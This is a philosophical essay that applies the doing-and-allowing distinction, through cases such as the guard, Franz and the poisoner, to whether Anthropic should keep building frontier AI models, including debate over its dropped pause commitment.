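But George has not yet taken the job. If he refuses, the laboratory will carry on as before, and he will not have removed any protection. Anthropic's founders were in George's position when they decided whether to start a company. A developer already at the frontier is more like George if he had taken the job five years ago, quietly slowed the research, and now wanted to resign, knowing that the keener chemist would replace him. McMahan would presumably say that George was only ceasing to hold the research back. The other chemist would still be the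 one pursuing it eagerly, so Williams's distinction would still apply. However, George could no longer say that he had stayed out of weapons research, and other people might have come to rely on his being there.

George's choice is also private. Williams thought it was unlikely to influence anyone, and that other chemists had probably made up their minds. A leading company's halt would be public, and it might change what rivals and governments did. The consequentialist case for George taking the job depends on the older chemist being right that the research will go on regardless, and a company cannot take for granted that its rivals' work would.

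A company also has no life of its own to lose, as George does. Williams's deeper complaint was that utilitarianism requires people to set aside the commitments their lives are about whenever doing so would produce a better outcome. An engineer who refuses to help build the next model can make that complaint more directly than a board of directors can. The complaint is also less convincing from a company that set out to counter reckless developers. Responding to their plans was its project from the start, so it can hardly object that they are dictating its decisions.

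### The guard who leaves a post

Suppose a night guard leaves a warehouse before his shift ends, and thieves empty it. The thieves acted freely and knowingly, and the guard did not want them to succeed. Blaming them would still not excuse him, because his job was to guard against such choices. Under McMahan's rule, he merely allowed the theft, since he stopped an effort of his own, but he had a duty not to allow it.

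The *Causation in the Law* entry describes a real case of this kind, *Dorset Yacht*, in which a British government department sent young offenders in its custody on an outing to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. Their behaviour was fairly predictable, and the department was responsible under negligence law even though the offenders had made their own choices.

That department had authority over the offenders and had brought them to the yachts. An AI company has no such authority over its rivals, but it does over its own models, which it can restrict, monitor and switch off. The custodian's duty therefore applies most clearly to the company's own models. If those models were getting out of control, the duty would be a reason to stop training stronger ones, even if less careful rivals carried on.

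The guard acquired his duty by accepting a job. His employer relied on him and would have found another guard if he had refused. Nobody has given a cautious developer the job of restraining its rivals, so if it has this duty, it must have taken it on by its own choice.

A company does not seem to take on a duty to protect the public just by saying that it exists to make AI development safer. A charity that exists to fight malaria may close without wronging villages it could have reached but never visited. It would have a duty to a village where it had begun to treat patients, especially if it had persuaded the local clinic to leave malaria to it. If a government had relied on an AI company in this way, the company would have a similar duty to the public that government serves. Explicit promises could also create duties.

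It is even harder to explain how the company could owe the duty to everyone. The warehouse's owner can instruct the guard, check his work or dismiss him. The public can do these things to a private company only through a government. A company that claimed to be humanity's guard would have the authority of the post without answering to anybody. Its employees have a stronger complaint, since some of them joined because of its stated purpose. But it probably owes them only honesty about whether it is still pursuing that purpose, and they can leave if it is not.

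Even a real duty of this kind would not always require the company to stay at the frontier. A guard whose lamp is leaking fuel should put it out, even though darkness helps thieves, and then lock the doors, call the owner and ask for someone to replace him. Likewise, a cautious developer that thought its own systems had become too dangerous could stop building them without abandoning its purpose. As it withdrew, the duty would require it to warn governments early, explain what it expected its rivals to do, and continue the safety work that did not depend on training stronger models.

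Williams warned that it is bad faith to suppose that a person's role settles all of their responsibilities. People who are not guards should still raise the alarm if they see thieves breaking in. Likewise, a company that had never claimed to be making AI safer would still have to speak up if it alone knew that a rival was about to release a disastrous system.

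## What carrying on does, and what past conduct adds

If a cautious developer keeps training powerful systems, one of them may cause a catastrophe. The developer will then have done harm on almost any account. Foot would say that it started the harmful sequence, and Quinn that its most direct contribution was an action. On Woollard's account, an unbroken chain of substantial facts would lead from the training run to the victims. It would not matter that the developer never wanted the catastrophe, since people can do harm without intending it.

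Anyone who accepts the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing has to compare two kinds of risk. By carrying on, the company risks doing harm itself, whereas by stopping it would probably only allow whatever harm its rivals then cause.

### "Someone else would have done it"

The company might answer that a rival would have built a similar system and caused the same disaster. Frances Howard-Snyder, who wrote the original 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, described a case that tests this defence. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death, as the Gestapo routinely does. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Franz still killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder says that Hans's readiness to step in "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

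She makes a similar point with Sassan, the assassin who shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to fire if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died almost whatever Sassan did, so Bennett's test implies that Sassan only let him die. Bennett suggested asking why Victor died at that particular moment, since he would have lived slightly longer under most of Sassan's alternatives. Howard-Snyder replied that we can give Baxter a faster gun, so that Victor dies at the same instant whoever fires. Sassan would still have killed him, so having a substitute ready does not turn doing harm into allowing it.

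But Franz and Sassan do their victims no good by acting first, whereas a cautious developer believes that its work makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose that Baxter never misses, and that Sassan takes the job so that he can aim wide and give Victor a four in five chance of surviving. If the bullet hits Victor anyway, Sassan has killed him, but he can offer a justification that Franz could not. The developer's best defence is of this kind, and it depends on how much the developer improves people's chances. The existence of reckless rivals is not enough to show that.

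### How much restraint would justify carrying on

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that if the company stops, there is a 10% risk, R, that its rivals will cause a catastrophe. If the company carries on, its own systems add a 2% risk, s, but its work also removes a share of the rivals' risk, h.

The total risk is R if the company stops and roughly (1 − h)R + s if it carries on, so carrying on is safer when hR > s. With these numbers, the company has to remove more than 20% of its rivals' risk (h > 20%) to make up for its own. If only outcomes matter, this is the only threshold.

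Now suppose that doing harm weighs three times as much as allowing it. The company's own 2% then counts as 6%. We compare this with hR, the risk that stopping would let back in, because the rest of the rivals' risk exists either way. How much hR counts depends on whether we classify stopping as doing harm or allowing it.

| How stopping is classified | Weight on hR | Carrying on is better when | h must exceed |
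|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing harm | 1 | 10h > 6 | 60% |
| Enabling harm | 2 | 20h > 6 | 30% |
| Doing harm | 3 | 30h > 6 | 20% |

Most accounts classify a plain halt as allowing harm, so the company would usually need to meet the 60% threshold. If the halt counted as doing harm, the weights would cancel out and the company would face the same threshold as a consequentialist. Classifying the halt this way therefore makes carrying on easier to justify, but it cannot justify carrying on when that would make people less safe.

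The thresholds rise quickly with the company's own risk. If s were 4%, the company would need to remove 40% of the rivals' risk to make people safer. If stopping were allowing harm, the threshold would be 120%, so carrying on would be unjustified even if it made the rivals perfectly safe. If the company speeds its rivals up more than it restrains them, h is negative and the argument for carrying on fails. There is too little public evidence to determine h.

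Howard-Snyder's cases also affect what belongs in s. A consequentialist can leave out any catastrophe that a rival would have caused anyway, because the outcome is the same. Someone who gives extra weight to doing harm cannot so easily leave it out, since Hans's readiness to replace Franz did not make Franz's conduct any less wrong.

### Why many defenders of the distinction reject weights

Many philosophers who accept the Doctrine would object to the table because they do not think doing harm differs from allowing it only in weight. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Quinn thought that doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, not that it is worse by some amount that could be weighed.

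Shelly Kagan criticised the assumption that we can work out how right or wrong an act is by adding up the separate effects of each relevant factor. He asked why we should add the effects rather than, say, multiply them. Kamm holds that the same feature can matter differently in different contexts. If they are right, the distinction might matter in one case and make no difference in another that looks much like it.

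Two cases show why it is hard to find a single weight for killing relative to letting die. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may turn it, which suggests that killing weighs less than five times as much as letting die. In the second, from Kamm, a driver is taking five people to hospital for protection against a plague of poisonous snakes, and one healthy person is blocking the road. Driving over that person seems wrong, which suggests that killing weighs more than five times as much. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the bystander case, later decided that turning the trolley was wrong too. That would remove the conflict, but most people disagree with her.

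Without weights, we have to ask what kind of act it is to carry on. A company that trains a new model creates a new danger, so it is more like the driver than the bystander, who redirects a danger that already exists. This makes its conduct harder to justify.

On the other hand, the bystander and the driver would both kill one person to save others, while a worldwide AI catastrophe would threaten much the same people whichever company caused it. We readily accept a smaller harm that protects the same person from a larger one, as when a passer-by breaks a man's arm while dragging him from the path of a train. If the company lowers everyone's total risk, its conduct looks more like the passer-by's, and the threshold of 20% seems more reasonable than 60%.

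Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost everything we do will lead to unforeseeable harms long after our deaths, so the Doctrine seems to require us to do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh's reply depends on whether an act, judged beforehand, raises anyone's risk of harm. If the stricter standard for doing harm applies only to acts that raise someone's risk, a company that lowered everyone's risk would not have to meet it.

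But Quinn defended the Doctrine because he thought people should have a say in what happens to them. The passer-by has no time to ask the man for permission, but an AI company has time to ask the public, which can answer through its governments. A company that imposed a 2% risk on everyone because it had calculated that this was good for them would be treating their consent as unnecessary. It would also be relying on its own calculation, and would profit if the result favored imposing the risk.

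### If the distinction carries no weight

Some philosophers would reject the higher thresholds altogether. Rachels held in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. He admitted that this might seem wildly implausible, since people who spend money on trivial things while others starve may feel a little guilty but do not feel like murderers.

*Shouldn't it matter to the victim* objects to the Doctrine on the grounds that the difference between doing and allowing harm does not matter, in the right way, to the people who might be harmed. Someone who died in an AI catastrophe would lose as much whether a careful company had caused it or had stopped work and let a careless one cause it.

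Howard-Snyder ended the 2002 entry as a sceptic. She suggested that "the distinction" is several overlapping distinctions, including Bennett's and the one the absence test draws, and she found no decisive reason to think that any of them matters morally. She thought our intuitions that they do matter come partly from other differences, such as whether people intend a harm and how easily they could avoid it. She admitted that this does not explain all of those intuitions, which leaves a conflict between theory and our judgments about cases.

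McMahan, who did much to work out how the distinction applies to withdrawn protection, also had doubts. At the end of *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, he imagined a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. If the two die, one more life is lost, with all the good it would have contained. He found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than that loss.

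If the sceptics are right, only the 20% threshold matters, not whether stopping counts as doing, enabling or allowing harm. This does not necessarily favour carrying on. A company would be right to continue if it removed 30% of its rivals' risk but wrong to if it removed 10%, and in neither case could it excuse itself by saying that it had only allowed the harm it failed to prevent.

Defenders can reply that McMahan assumes in his question that the Doctrine values an act more highly than a life. Quinn's version concerns what may justify treating someone in a certain way, so it does not rank acts and lives on one scale. Samuel Scheffler adds that we already take special responsibility for what we do when we hold ourselves to moral requirements, because regulating our own conduct is itself something we do. This is a good reason to think we need some distinction of this kind, but it does not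 show that the distinction is strong enough to outweigh a much higher risk of global catastrophe. McMahan's doubt becomes more persuasive as the difference in risk grows.

### The poisoner who can still warn her victim

The numbers are based on the assumption that the company's past did not contribute to the danger from rivals. If the company helped to create that danger, its position is more like that of a poisoner. In a case that Jason Hanna devised and others have adapted, a woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning, and her victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she does not commit a second act of killing, but she lets what she did that morning become a killing. Ingmar Persson calls this letting oneself do harm.

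Two judgments about the poisoner support different views of how bad her silence is. If she has time either to warn her victim or to save two strangers from drowning, most people think she must warn the victim, although we would normally save the larger number. This makes her silence seem worse than merely allowing a death. But if two people are about to drink the tea and she can reach them only by running over a stranger trapped on the road, most people think she may not do it. If staying silent were as bad as killing two people, killing one person to warn them ought to be easier to defend.

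Persson first presented the problem as a paradox in which the Doctrine both permits and forbids the poisoner to let her victim die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* objects that most defenders contrast doing harm with *merely* allowing it, and the poisoner does more than merely allow harm. Persson also asked why people should care more about their own wrongs than about everyone else's, and thought that doing so might be a kind of moral self-indulgence.

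Unruh answers in *Letting Climate Change* that people have special obligations to those they have wronged by putting them at risk. These obligations are stronger than the ordinary duty to help strangers, but not strong enough to justify killing somebody else. She therefore classifies the poisoner's silence as an unusual case of allowing harm. She thinks the obligation can remain even if the poisoner was not to blame, for example if someone had mislabelled the sugar jar. It can also remain when the poisoner is unsure what she put in the tea. If she is only 75% sure that she used arsenic and not sugar, it still seems permissible for her to hurry back to the teapot instead of saving five strangers who have certainly taken arsenic.

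Unruh argues that cases of letting oneself do harm are common because many harms take a long time to arrive. If a government paid for coal-fired power stations and, 50 years later, could prevent the resulting climate damage but does not, it lets itself do harm, even though different people are in office. She thinks companies can also last long enough as agents to be in this position. They would have to do more than stop adding to the danger, because the harm they have already set in motion would continue.

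### The charge that Anthropic fed the race

Critics make this kind of charge against Anthropic. They argue that the harm began before the company existed, when Dario Amodei and several of its other founders worked at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and pushed to make them much larger as quickly as possible. He and his colleagues also published research showing how models improved with more data and computing power. Critics say that GPT-3 drew researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta towards large language models, and that competition from Anthropic later added to the pressure.

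Critics also say that people believed Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. Ruben Bloom, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not doing so. Mowshowitz allows that Anthropic may never have strictly promised this, but says the company must have known what people believed and did not correct them, even though some were choosing jobs on that basis. By the spring of 2026, he considered Anthropic's models clearly the most advanced.

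Amodei and his colleagues expected somebody else to build larger models soon if they did not, and hoped a lead would give them time to make those models safe before release. Critics reply that no other company was then ready to spend so much on building them, and that Google and Chinese companies committed fully only after ChatGPT succeeded. Anthropic has defended its present work in a similar way. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping would not make sense if others were going ahead and the company was not "actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem".

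Franz could have made a similar defence. If Anthropic's systems added nothing to the total risk only because rivals would have built equally dangerous ones, Anthropic would still be responsible for any harm its own systems did. Kaplan's condition is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field. Amodei's stronger defence is that a well-run Anthropic makes AI less dangerous overall, which would mean h is large enough to offset both the company's own risk and its acceleration of the field.

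Responsibility for the early work is less clear. Anthropic did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3, so by Unruh's standard responsibility for that training belongs to OpenAI and the individuals who took part. Anthropic can be responsible only for what it has done since its founding in 2021. Much of the danger also comes from the later choices of rivals, who were free not to race.

If Anthropic started the race, as its accusers say, and so helped to make its rivals dangerous, it has a special obligation to protect people from them, as the poisoner does to warn her victim. Stopping would then be harder to justify than for a company with no part in the race. In the invented example, hR would count for more than 1 and the threshold would fall below 60%. The accusation, if true, therefore gives Anthropic a reason to go on restraining its rivals if it can, and does not by itself show that it must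 stop.

But the poisoner may not run over a stranger to reach the teapot, and a company's obligation to undo an old danger does not always allow it to put people in new danger. The obligation most clearly requires measures that create no danger, such as warning governments, supporting regulation and sharing its safety research. A company that said it had to build stronger systems to make up for its past would first need to show that these measures were not enough.

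One of Hanna's cases resembles the company's situation. An agent has started something that will kill five people. She presses a button that saves them but will kill someone else. She can now press a second button that cancels the first, which would spare that person but let the five die. For a company that had contributed to the AI race and then tried to restrain its rivals by building dangerous systems of its own, stopping would be like pressing the second button. It would end the danger from its own systems but bring back a danger it had helped create.

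Hanna thinks defenders of the Doctrine would presumably tell the agent to press the second button. If it was wrong to press the first, it would be strange to let its effects continue when she could easily stop them. Unruh suggests the opposite answer is also possible, because the five are now safe and pressing the second button would put them back in danger. She thinks the Doctrine doesn't clearly support either answer. So even a critic who is sure that Anthropic should never have joined the race can reasonably be unsure whether it should leave.

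### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its rule that it would pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. A promise to pause makes carrying on harder to justify, whereas a promise to protect people would count against stopping. It is disputed whether Anthropic had promised to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies with METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, defended the change. He said a long voluntary pause had never been one of his main aims. He said he had wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safety, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal also suggested that a company could keep an exception in case others rushed ahead.

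Karnofsky mainly argued that rigid commitments work badly when companies know too little to choose them wisely. He expected Anthropic's next models to require security that it could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He thought a pause of that length would be a mistake, and that the rule put pressure on staff to argue that a model had not reached the threshold. He wished the first policy had not sounded so much like a promise to pause unilaterally, and preferred to correct the policy early rather than when the company was about to break it.

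The critics cite the policy's wording and its defenders' statements. According to Mowshowitz, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had rebuked a sceptic by quoting the policy's words "we commit to pause". Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as ropes bound Ulysses to the mast. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also criticised the change, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones.

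The exception in the earlier policy was also narrower than the new rule. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without similar protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz objects that the company is now willing to cross such thresholds first. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn.

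Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks the new policy is better, conceded much of the criticism. He wrote that the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. But he doubted that the commitments had made regulation less likely, since they were meant to show governments what rules might work.

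Anthropic had openly kept the right to revise its policy, so it did not break an unconditional promise. But people can reasonably rely on an assurance that falls short of a promise, especially when the company's staff use it to answer their doubts. Based on Thomas and Habryka's evidence, Anthropic encouraged that reliance and benefited from it, and it owes those people more than a reminder that the policy could always change.

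This does not mean that Anthropic must pause now because it once said it would. Habryka thinks the company should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause, but he doesn't base this on the old policy, which he considers unworkable. He would let the company abandon the policy and hold it accountable for having made it. This seems right. A man who has promised to stay out of the water should still go in to save a drowning child, though he owes an explanation to the person he promised. Anthropic's assurance is a weak reason to stop if carrying on really does protect people, and if carrying on doesn't protect them, the company should stop whatever it promised.

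The broken assurance may still weaken the protection that carrying on provides. Mowshowitz thinks it will make coordination harder, both among AI companies and between them and governments, and Anthropic's influence on its rivals depends partly on whether others believe what it says. He expects the company to use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and has promised to admit he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period even though doing so seriously hurts it.
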